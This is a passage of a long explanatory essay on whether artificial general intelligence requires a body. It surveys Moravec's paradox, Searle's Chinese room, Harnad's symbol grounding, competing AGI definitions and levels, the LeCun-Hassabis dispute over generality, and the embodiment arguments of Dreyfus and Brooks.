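# Does general intelligence need a body? Degrees of AGI and the argument over embodiment

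## What it means to say that intelligence needs a body

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with broad ability at or above human level. Researchers disagree about how broad and how strong that ability must be, and also about whether a machine could reach it without a body. Every creature that people ordinarily call intelligent has a body, but the AI systems with the widest range of abilities in 2026 do not. Most of them are large language models, which run in data centers and were trained in large part on text. Whether this difference matters depends on what a body is supposed to contribute, and people who say that intelligence needs one mean several different things.

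### How a language model learns

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a very large set of simple computing units joined by connections that each have an adjustable number called a weight. Developers first train it to predict text. They cut a vast body of writing into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and have the network assign a probability to every token that might come next. If the text runs "the cup fell off the" and the next token is "table", training adjusts the weights to make "table" slightly more probable. Formally, training minimizes the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually followed. The network learns about cups only because doing so helps it predict the words around them.

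Developers then train the model further by having people compare its answers and adjusting the weights to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. Models also practice by trial and error on problems whose solutions a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Most current models also take in images. An encoder turns patches of a picture into lists of numbers, which the network processes together with the tokens. They also act through software. The model writes a command in an agreed format, a program carries out the web search, calculation or click on a page, and the result comes back as new input. Ma and Narayanan note in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) that this kind of interaction significantly improves performance. Anyone who argues against learning from text alone therefore has to address whether pictures and tools change anything.

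### Moravec's paradox

The suspicion that AI had left out the hard part of intelligence came largely from robotics. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to get computers to adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. Erdil (2024) illustrates this contrast, known as Moravec's paradox, with two tasks in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but they didn't match people at picking out each cat in a photograph until the 2010s.

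*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes how the problem came to light. By 1965 programs could prove theorems in logic and geometry and solve calculus problems, about as well as college freshmen. In the early 1970s laboratories at MIT and Stanford connected their computers to cameras and robot arms, but the best control programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Moravec estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the real world.

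His explanation was evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, the survival of human ancestors had depended on seeing and moving, and large parts of the brain became efficiently organized for these tasks. Rational thought is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old. People are not very good at it in absolute terms, but they had nothing to compare themselves with until computers arrived. Sensorimotor skill, meaning perceiving and moving in the physical world, seems easy only because the brain does it so well.

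The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputes both Moravec's paradox and the usual explanation for it. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay for AI as Normal Technology from January 2026, he points out that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. When those tasks are left out, the rest are bound to look paradoxical. Computer vision was a standard example of what machines could not do until deep learning brought a breakthrough around 2012. Narayanan also suspects that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill, and may be impossible to learn without the abilities that animal brains acquired first. Moravec also thought that reasoning works only because older sensorimotor knowledge supports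 it, so the two are closer on this point than the essay's title suggests.

Narayanan's point about selection is a good reason not to use the paradox as a forecast, though it doesn't change the fact that robots lagged behind reasoning programs for decades. That lag shows how hard engineers found robotics, but a task can be very hard to engineer without being necessary for thought.

### The Turing test, the Chinese room and symbol grounding

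The British mathematician Alan Turing deliberately excluded the body from his test of machine intelligence. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a person and a machine, and has to say which is which. Because typing hides voice and appearance, the game draws what Turing called "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man". He considered this an advantage, since he did not want to penalize a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an airplane. He expected that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Ma and Narayanan cite a 2025 paper by Cameron Jones and Benjamin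 Bergen as showing that modern LLMs can pass the test.

The philosopher John Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, brains, and programs* that a machine could pass the Turing test and still understand nothing. He imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and rules in English for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside send in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to send symbols back. In time his answers are as good as a native speaker's, though he does not understand a word. Searle argued that a computer does no more than he does in the room, so running a program cannot by itself amount to understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that his wider target was functionalism, the view that a mind is defined by what its states do and not by what it is made of.

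Some critics answered that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replied that he could memorize the rules, do all the work in his head, and still have no idea that the story was about a hamburger. Defenders of the system can insist that a second understanding, separate from his own, would then exist inside him, but Searle thought this assumed what they had to prove. Other critics proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle replied that the camera would send more uninterpreted symbols into the room, and that some of the symbols the man sent out would move the robot's legs without his knowing it. So the Chinese room is a poor argument for giving computers bodies. Searle thought computers lacked the causal power of a brain or of something equivalent to it.

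The psychologist Stevan Harnad thought the problem could be solved. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how a machine's symbols could have meaning for the machine itself, when so far they had meaning only for the people reading them. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a second language from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where each entry leads to more symbols the learner cannot read. People who decipher ancient scripts manage something similar, but they can draw on a first language and experience of the world. Harnad thought it would be impossible to learn Chinese this way as a first language, and he considered this case the fairer comparison with a purely symbolic program. In his view, such a program lacks grounding, which is a link between a system's symbols or internal states and the things they are about, made by something other than more symbols.

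Harnad's own solution builds the link up from the senses. A system first needs internal copies of the shapes that things such as horses cast on the eye, which let it tell one horse from another. It then needs detectors for the features that separate horses from everything else, and the word "horse" attaches to those detectors. Once some words are grounded this way, definitions of the form "an X is a Y that is Z" can ground others. Blondin-Massé and colleagues used graph theory to analyze this process in *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008). Dictionary definitions are circular, so nobody can learn an entire dictionary from itself, but a reader who already knows a certain kernel of words can learn all the rest from definitions alone. So even Harnad, who later called for a robotic version of the Turing test, requires only some words to be grounded directly in the senses.

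It is not obvious whether these arguments apply to LLMs. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) observes that Harnad was targeting programs that manipulate explicit symbols by rule. Searle's argument covers neural networks as well. LLMs are neural networks, and Harnad proposed using neural networks to learn the features of horses, but he had in mind networks that receive sensory input. A model trained only on text is in a similar position to the dictionary reader, except that it has an enormous record of people using words, while the reader has only definitions.

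### Four senses of embodiment

Having a body can mean anything from running on a chip to being alive. *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?* (Ziemke, 2003) identifies six notions of embodiment in cognitive science and AI, some of which overlap. Most of the argument about AI concerns four senses of the word.

In the ordinary sense, a body is a physical robot body, with sensors and motors that connect it to its surroundings. The form of such a body can replace some of the processing the robot would otherwise need. Ziemke describes a wheeled robot that Lund, Webb and Hallam used in 1998 to model how crickets find the source of a sound. They placed its two microphones as far apart as a cricket's ears, and this spacing reduced the processing needed to respond to the right frequencies.

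A body can also exist in a simulation, which researchers call virtual embodiment. When a simulated figure moves, simulated physics determines what it senses next. Usage can vary even within a single paper. Ma and Narayanan count virtual bodies as a kind of embodiment in their introduction, but then define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world.

A living body is a much stricter requirement. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela held that cognition is, roughly, what living systems do in interaction with their environment, and that a living system differs from a manufactured machine because it continually produces its own components. Such a body must also keep itself going or die. A robot built on an assembly line does not meet this requirement, however dexterous it is. Ma and Narayanan reply that survival is just a difficult, very long-term goal, and that a complex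 enough digital environment could set a goal as demanding. Their reply works only if staying alive matters because it is difficult, which Maturana and Varela's followers would deny.

At the other extreme, computers already have bodies in the sense that every program runs on hardware. Ma and Narayanan object that a computer's physical form has no influence on what it computes. A simpler objection is that a sense this broad excludes almost nothing. Ziemke quotes a definition by Quick and colleagues under which a system is embodied in an environment whenever each has states that can disturb the other's state. A granite outcrop in Antarctica meets this definition, because the wind acts on the rock and the rock alters the flow of the wind.

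### Four claims about what a body is needed for

"Needs", like "body", can mean several things. The strongest claim is that a body is constitutive of intelligence, meaning that it is part of what intelligence is. Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier, in a 1999 passage that Ziemke quotes, wrote that intelligence cannot exist merely as an abstract algorithm and "requires a physical instantiation, a body". Newen and Gallagher (2026), in *4E Cognition*, use a car to explain what constitutive means. A motor is constitutive of a car, while fuel is only causally relevant, because a car with an empty tank is still a car. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition*, critics of embodied cognition say that the body's role is merely causal, which would make it more like the fuel.

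Newen and Gallagher also distinguish a weak thesis from a strong one. According to the weak thesis, understanding a word like "kick" consists partly of activity in the brain areas that deal with the foot. According to the strong thesis, the anatomy, posture and movement of the body outside the brain are also part of thinking. Only the strong thesis gives a direct reason to build a machine with limbs, since the weak one requires only activity inside the brain.

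A developmental claim holds that a mind could not develop without a body, though a grown mind might do without one. According to Ziemke, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus came close to this claim in 1996. Dreyfus wrote that a neural network with no up or down, front or back, or inside or outside would be at a serious disadvantage in learning to cope with the human world, and that the odds against its generalizing as people do were "overwhelming". Turing had taken the opposite view. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that education can succeed as long as teacher and pupil have some way to communicate in both directions. Keller's case shows that a learner can manage without sight and hearing, but it is weak evidence against Dreyfus's view because she could still touch, move and get hungry.

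Someone may reject both of these claims and still think that a body is the easiest route in practice. Moravec expected robotics to make the fastest progress on the hardest problems, with engineers adding abilities a few at a time, roughly in the order animals evolved them. He predicted robots with the brain power of a reptile in the first decade of the 2000s and robots that reason in the 2030s. Ma and Narayanan deny that intelligence requires a body, but they concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in embodied systems, because a rich and consistent simulated world is so hard to build.

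The remaining claim is that the definition of "AGI" includes physical skill. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. If that is the standard for AGI, a machine must be able to do physical work such as bricklaying to meet it, however well it thinks.

Evidence against one of these claims may not count against the others. If a program without a body could learn any office job as quickly as a person, that would be strong evidence against Dreyfus, but it wouldn't trouble someone whose definition of general intelligence includes bricklaying. If robots reached general intelligence first, Moravec would have been right about the route, but another route might still exist. The constitutive claim is the hardest to test, because its defenders can accept that a program without a body performed a task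 and still deny that it did so intelligently, whatever the task.

There are three broad positions in the debate. The first is that intelligence needs a body, either as a part of thinking or as a condition for learning to think. The second, which the computer scientist Yann LeCun defends, is that intelligence needs contact with a rich world but no physical body, since a simulated world would do. The third is that it needs neither, because intelligence consists of processing information, which a system can learn to do well enough from symbols alone.

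## Degrees of general intelligence, and whether physical skill counts

People use "low-level" and "high-level" AGI in two senses. The first is degree. A low-level AGI has broad competence at about the level of an ordinary person, with gaps, while a high-level AGI matches or beats people across the whole range of human ability, including its best achievements. The second sense comes from psychologists' distinction between low-level and high-level processing. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, applies this distinction to vision, where detecting an edge or a color is low-level perception and understanding a scene is high-level. By extension, "low-level" AGI would mean sensorimotor skill and "high-level" AGI would mean reasoning.

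The two readings can lead to opposite descriptions of the same machine. If the labels refer to degree, a program that writes good legal letters but can't pick up a cup might be a low-level AGI. On the other reading, it has high-level skills but lacks low-level ones. From here on, the labels refer only to degree. Other authors call low-level AGI minimal, emerging or weak, and high-level AGI full. Whether either kind must include sensorimotor skill is a separate question, and people who define AGI disagree about it.

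### Intelligence as a mathematical quantity

The most exact definition comes from Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that acts, such as a person or a program. The agent and its environment take turns. The environment supplies an observation and a reward, which is a number, and the agent chooses an action. In chess, the observation would be the position on the board, and the reward would come with a win. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is then

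Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Here *π* is the agent, or more precisely the rule it uses to pick its next action from everything that has happened so far. The letter *μ* stands for an environment, and Σ means adding up the results for every environment that a computer program could describe. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which never exceeds 1. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The term 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is a weight that halves with every extra bit, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits about a millionth.

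Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They gave simpler ones more weight so that, on average, agents would do well by preferring simple explanations. For example, someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, has very low universal intelligence. It excels in one environment with a small weight and is useless in the rest. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards.

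The formula does not require a body, since an agent may have any sensors and any means of acting, and having a body would add little to an agent's score. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score. A kitchen would take far more than 100 bits to describe, so skill in kitchens would barely affect it. The same paper objects that the score depends on the choice of reference machine, the idealized computer used to measure the length of programs. Nobody can calculate *K* exactly, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) concedes that the definition is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

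In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. He thinks it is a mistake to equate intelligence with skill, because a developer can produce skill at almost any task by supplying enough practice or built-in knowledge. His measure accounts for the system's initial knowledge, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from those it had already met. If two chess programs begin with the same knowledge and reach the same strength, one after a thousand games and the other after a hundred million, they are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent by this measure. Chollet also holds that intelligence is always relative to a range of tasks, and that researchers should compare general AI with people, with both starting from similar basic knowledge.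 Physical tasks count if the chosen range includes them.

### Levels, paid work and percentages

Most later definitions compare a machine's performance with that of people. *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), also from Google DeepMind, rates performance and generality separately. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarizes the thresholds. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everybody. Each rank can apply to a narrow AI or a general one. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is a Virtuoso narrow AI, and the chatbots of 2023 were Emerging AGI.

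In this scheme, a general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that Morris and colleagues think physical ability adds to generality but is not required for it. A more serious weakness is that they never listed the tasks. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* points out that they did not specify how many tasks a system must handle to count as general rather than narrow, or how to establish the human level on each. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also object to treating generality as all or nothing, and propose five levels instead.

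Legg now uses a simpler scale that closely matches the distinction between low-level and high-level AGI. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he describes minimal AGI as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the entire range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg also proposes a test in which a system would have to pass a broad set of typical human tasks, and then teams with full access to its workings would spend months looking for one that it fails. This makes up for the missing task list, because people searching for a failure will try tasks that a fixed exam would leave out.

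OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in *AGI*, a briefing by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Employers pay for nursing and bricklaying, so physical skill seems to count. But the definition requires outperforming humans only at "most" valuable work, so a system with no body could meet it in an economy where desk work made up more than half the value of all work. The definition also doesn't specify whether "most" is measured by jobs, hours or wages.

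*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed scoring system. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The scoring is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of research into which test scores tend to rise and fall together. The paper selects ten components, weights them equally, and adapts human tests for machines. GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023, scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57 percent.

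| Component (maximum 10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero for storing new information from experience. AGI requires 100 percent, so higher scores elsewhere cannot make up for that zero, and a high total does not necessarily mean that a model is close to AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the same point when it concludes that the models tested in 2025 do not pass. The scale also stops at the level of an educated adult. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so a later model that proves new theorems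 would score no higher in that subject.

The scores are also out of date. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on the project's website. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, scores GPT-4 at 126, GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) at 155 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) at 162. These figures don't convert into AGI percentages, but they make it unlikely that the best models of late 2026 would still score only 57 percent.

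Burnell and colleagues, whose paper builds on *Levels of AGI*, prefer a profile of separate scores to a single total. They would test machines on ten mental faculties, from perception to social cognition, and compare the results with those of a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system that beat the median person on all ten would be close to low-level AGI, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would be close to high-level AGI. They warn, however, that even a large sample would miss some of what people can do.

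### How physical tasks dropped out

Early descriptions of general machine intelligence included physical work. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare and tell jokes, but also "grease a car" and "have a fight". When the physicist Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, he meant systems usable in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need human intelligence. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, later suggested a test in which a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee.

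The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. She said AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Current usage fits this account. METR uses the term for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describes AGI in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* as being able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer.

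| Definition | What a machine has to do | Do physical tasks count? |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Earn rewards across all computable environments | Yes, but with very little weight |
| Chollet | Learn new skills efficiently | Only if the chosen range of tasks includes them |
| Wozniak's coffee test | Make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen | Yes |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | Yes, although desk work alone might amount to "most" |
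| Morris and colleagues | Match skilled adults at a wide range of tasks | No, though physical ability adds to generality |
| Legg's minimal and full AGI | Do typical, or all, human cognitive tasks | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Match a well-educated adult on ten abilities | No |
| Burnell and colleagues | Match a sample of adults on ten faculties | Partly: they list motor control but not touch or smell in detail |

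If Mitchell is right, researchers narrowed the definition because robotics was hard, without having to show that physical skill was irrelevant to intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues do justify leaving out movement and touch, saying they want to measure what a mind can do rather than how good its sensors and moving parts are. But anyone who believes that the body is part of intelligence will deny that a test can separate the two.

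There is still a good case for leaving physical skill out of a test of general intelligence. A person who becomes paralyzed can no longer pass Wozniak's coffee test but is no less intelligent, so failing it does not by itself show a lack of intelligence. This example does not settle whether that person could have developed a mind without ever having moved.

Some roboticists have responded by creating separate terms for the physical skills that the common usage leaves out. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Toward Embodied AGI*, propose five levels modeled on those for self-driving cars, starting with robots that each do a single task. *Physical AI* (2026) uses "physical AGI" for a system that works across different tasks, surroundings and bodies, and acquires new abilities without a redesign for each task. These terms let people say that a machine has reached AGI but not physical AGI, a distinction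 that would have made little sense to Minsky.

### Is human intelligence general?

Definitions that compare machines with people assume that human intelligence is general, which LeCun rejects. On a podcast in December 2025, he called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" and said that people only have the illusion of being general, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. The psychologist Alison Gopnik had already told Scientific American that different problems call for different abilities, which can conflict. Her example was young children, who learn quickly and flexibly but are poor at long-term planning.

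LeCun and three co-authors developed the argument in a February 2026 paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that evolution made people good at what mattered for survival. In their view, we do not notice the tasks we are bad at, so we define generality by what humans can do and then conclude that humans are general. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. A programmer can now, without great difficulty, write software that plays much better than Carlsen, so they consider him good at chess only by human standards. On the podcast, LeCun said humans are limited at chess because their memory is too small to explore the huge tree of possible moves.

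Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialize to some degree in the kinds of problems it learns from. But he argued that brains are general in the sense that, like a Turing machine (an idealized computer that can carry out any computation), their architecture could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also thought that people's imperfect play at chess was less telling than their having invented the game with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Elon Musk wrote "Demis is right", according to a news story on Webull.

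Goldfeder and colleagues reply that Hassabis's condition removes everything that matters. Real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Their argument seems stronger to me, because an ordinary desktop computer can also run any program if it has enough memory, and nobody considers it generally intelligent for that reason.

The chess example is weaker. It shows that people play at a low level compared with machines, but generality is about how many different things a system can do. Carlsen can also cook, drive and learn a language, none of which the best chess program can do. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google treats skill and generality as independent, noting that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but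 barely articulate.

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with a different goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system would have it if it could adapt to outperform people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't, though they don't define "useful". They measure this by how quickly the system learns new skills. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's definition, but they reject human performance as the benchmark and refuse to call the result general. Physical tasks count, since they criticize Hassabis's definition of AGI for leaving out locomotion.

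Two parts of their proposal are in tension. They say the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry, and they expect specialized systems to win. Yet a single system that could learn to outperform people at any human task would count as AGI by almost anyone's definition.

### What the No Free Lunch theorem proves

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue on mathematical grounds that a truly general intelligence is not feasible. They cite David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that no learning or optimization method is best for every problem.

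A small example shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a hidden rule labels each of four objects "yes" or "no", and a learner sees three of the labels and has to guess the fourth. Of the 16 possible rules, two still fit after three labels, and they disagree about the last object. If every rule is equally likely, any method of guessing will be right half the time.

The argument depends on treating all rules as equally likely, and almost all possible rules are patternless. Among the rules for labeling a million objects, fewer than one in a million can be described by a program more than 20 bits shorter than the full list of labels. No learner can do well on the rest, and nobody needs one to. The world is full of regularities, such as that objects stay where someone puts them and that similar causes tend to have similar effects. A learner whose assumptions fit such a world can do better than chance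 on a vast range of problems in it. The claim that people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions has the same flaw, since nearly all of those functions are noise.

The No Free Lunch theorem does not apply to Legg and Hutter's definition, because the theorem averages over all environments equally, while their definition covers every computable environment but gives simple ones more weight. Under their measure some agents are better than others, and the best is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised. No real computer could run AIXI, which is a sound reason to doubt that anyone could build a perfect universal intelligence, but that reason comes from the limits of computation and not from the theorem.

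Goldfeder and colleagues make another version of the argument, based on resources. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each approaches zero. This assumes that each task needs its own share, but someone who learns arithmetic can use it in accounting, carpentry and physics without relearning it for each. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have a common structure, and can do harm when they compete for the same capacity. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger.

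If the theorem ruled out general intelligence, it would also rule out Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, because no system adapts faster than any other when averaged over all possible tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only useful tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues can do the same by limiting the tasks to what educated adults can do.

Hassabis had already accepted a more modest claim that still holds: with limited resources, a system built for one task will often beat a system that has to do everything. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is an example. But a general system can use AlphaFold as a tool instead of competing with it. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system together with its built-in tools, partly because developers often do not disclose which parts of the system are the model and which are tools.

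The dispute was mostly about what "general" means. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026, Hassabis called the AI systems of the time "nowhere near" human-level AGI, and LeCun agreed that language models were not a path to it.

### One model under several definitions

When OpenAI released Astra, one of the leading models of late 2026, on September 3, it suggested that AGI had arrived or was imminent. Whether that is true depends heavily on the definition of AGI. In a 2026 essay, the policy researcher Helen Toner explains that AI's abilities are so uneven that a machine can meet some definitions years before others, rather than meeting most of them at about the same time.

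The least demanding standard comes from Agüera y Arcas, who argues that AGI arrived with the first language models because mastering language opened up an unlimited range of tasks. By that standard, Astra is easily an AGI, and the chatbots of 2023 were AGIs too.

Under Morris and colleagues' scheme, Astra is at least an Emerging AGI. Whether it is Competent is harder to judge, because without an agreed list of tasks, a supporter and a critic could each choose examples that favor their side. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd applied several definitions to the models of early 2026. He found them expert at coding tasks of several hours but worse than almost everyone at managing projects longer than a couple of days, and concluded they were not yet Competent. Astra is a later and stronger model, so the case for calling it Competent is better.

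Legg's minimal AGI sets a stricter condition, since a single ordinary cognitive task that Astra reliably fails would disqualify it, however high its average score. No one could say that Astra had passed until people had spent months deliberately looking for such a task without finding one.

Hendrycks and colleagues have not published a score for Astra. To qualify, it would need full marks on all ten components, including long-term memory storage, on which GPT-5 scored zero. Todd expected GPT-5.4, with added software that lets it act as an agent, to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubted it would reach 100 percent.

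Chollet's definition is unfavorable to Astra for a different reason, which is the amount of text Astra had to learn from. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, complains in Musser's article that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet. Astra would still compare badly with a child if this reading were treated as its equivalent of evolution, and so as starting knowledge rather than experience. Chollet's measure also takes account of starting knowledge, and children are born without what Astra learned from the internet. Legg and Hutter's formula cannot settle whether Astra is generally intelligent, because it has no threshold and nobody can compute it, but it does support the judgment that Astra is more intelligent than Deep Blue.

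OpenAI's own charter sets one of the hardest standards for Astra to meet. Todd reads it as requiring that employers prefer an AI to a person for almost any job, and thought the models of early 2026 clearly fell short. A software model cannot lay bricks or lift a patient, so Astra could meet the standard only if desk work made up most of the value of all work and Astra outperformed people at it. Astra also falls short of Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which would require it to learn to outperform people at physical tasks.

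Connecting Astra to a capable robot could change whether it meets the standards set by OpenAI's charter, the coffee test and Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. The definitions of Morris, Legg and Hendrycks leave out physical tasks, so the robot could help Astra meet them only if acting in the world made the model better at thinking.

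## The case that intelligence needs a body

A robot body could make a language model better at thinking only if thinking depends in some way on perceiving and moving. Herbert Simon assumed it does not. He expected engineers to automate the work of a flexible central nervous system long before they could build flexible senses and limbs. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus asked what would happen to that plan if the work of the nervous system depended on the limbs.

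### Skill without rules

Dreyfus began with how people recognize things. A thin haze on an apple looks like dust to someone who thinks the apple is wax, and like moisture to someone who thinks it is fresh, so the viewer's idea of the whole determines how they see the detail. Someone who reaches for water and drinks milk by mistake tastes neither at first, and recognizes the milk only after guessing correctly what is in the glass. The programs of the time worked in the opposite direction, extracting definite features and combining them by rule.

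Following the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, Dreyfus thought that this sense of the whole comes from the body. A learner driver follows rules slowly and consciously, and at some point no longer needs them. In Dreyfus's view, the driver has by then acquired a skill that can handle situations no list of rules covers, and is not just following the same rules faster and unconsciously. Even feeling silk is a skill, because a person has to learn how to move a hand over it.

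Dreyfus listed three things that a body contributes and that computer programs lacked. The first is an expectation that is only partly definite. Someone who sees the front of a house, for example, expects it to have a back without having a particular back in mind. The second is that this expectation covers the whole object and gives the details their meaning. The third is that it carries over from one sense or limb to another, so people can recognize a rough surface with a hand, a foot or just a look. Dreyfus concluded that all intelligent behavior relies on bodily skill, and that a digital computer running rules could not have this skill, even with wheels and working arms. But he saw no reason in principle why someone could not build an artificial agent from parts sufficiently like those of a human being.

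The AI researcher Seymour Papert replied early and scornfully. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), he singled out for ridicule the argument that a computer could not reasonably be expected to move an arm fast enough to play ping-pong. He was right about that, since in 2024 a Google DeepMind robot arm beat every beginner it played at table tennis.

Speech is a more serious test, because Dreyfus chose it himself. He pointed out that listeners hear the same sound waves as different speech sounds depending on the meaning they expect, and he thought further progress toward a machine that types what people say was unlikely. Such machines are now common. They are neural networks that learned from recordings to interpret each sound using the words around it. They do much of what Dreyfus described, interpreting the parts through the whole, without having bodies. He was right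 that written rules would not be enough, but having a body was not the only alternative.

Dreyfus's later doubts about neural networks are harder to dismiss. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) argued that a network would need to share people's sense of which things are alike, and that this sense required human needs and something like a human body. Networks sometimes pick up on similarities that no person would notice. But human writing is full of judgments about similarity, and a model can learn many of them from it.

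### Robots that walk without a plan

Dreyfus argued from philosophy, and the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks argued from his work building robots. A typical mobile robot of the time turned its sensor readings into a symbolic description of the room, used that description to plan a route, and only then moved. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) proposed doing without the description. Brooks's "physical grounding hypothesis" holds that a system can be intelligent only if sensors and motors ground its representations in the physical world. In his experience, engineers who accepted this soon found little use for traditional symbols. He wrote that the world "is its own best model" because it is always up to date and leaves nothing out, so a robot can look again instead of relying on a stored description.

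His six-legged robot Genghis, which weighed about a kilogram, worked this way. Each leg had one motor to swing it back and forth and another to lift it. *A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network* (Brooks, 1989) describes its control system as a network of 57 simple programs, each with a few stored numbers and a timer, which send one another short messages. Brooks added them in eight stages without changing anything already in place, and the robot worked at every stage. A new program could override an older one by blocking its messages or replacing them.

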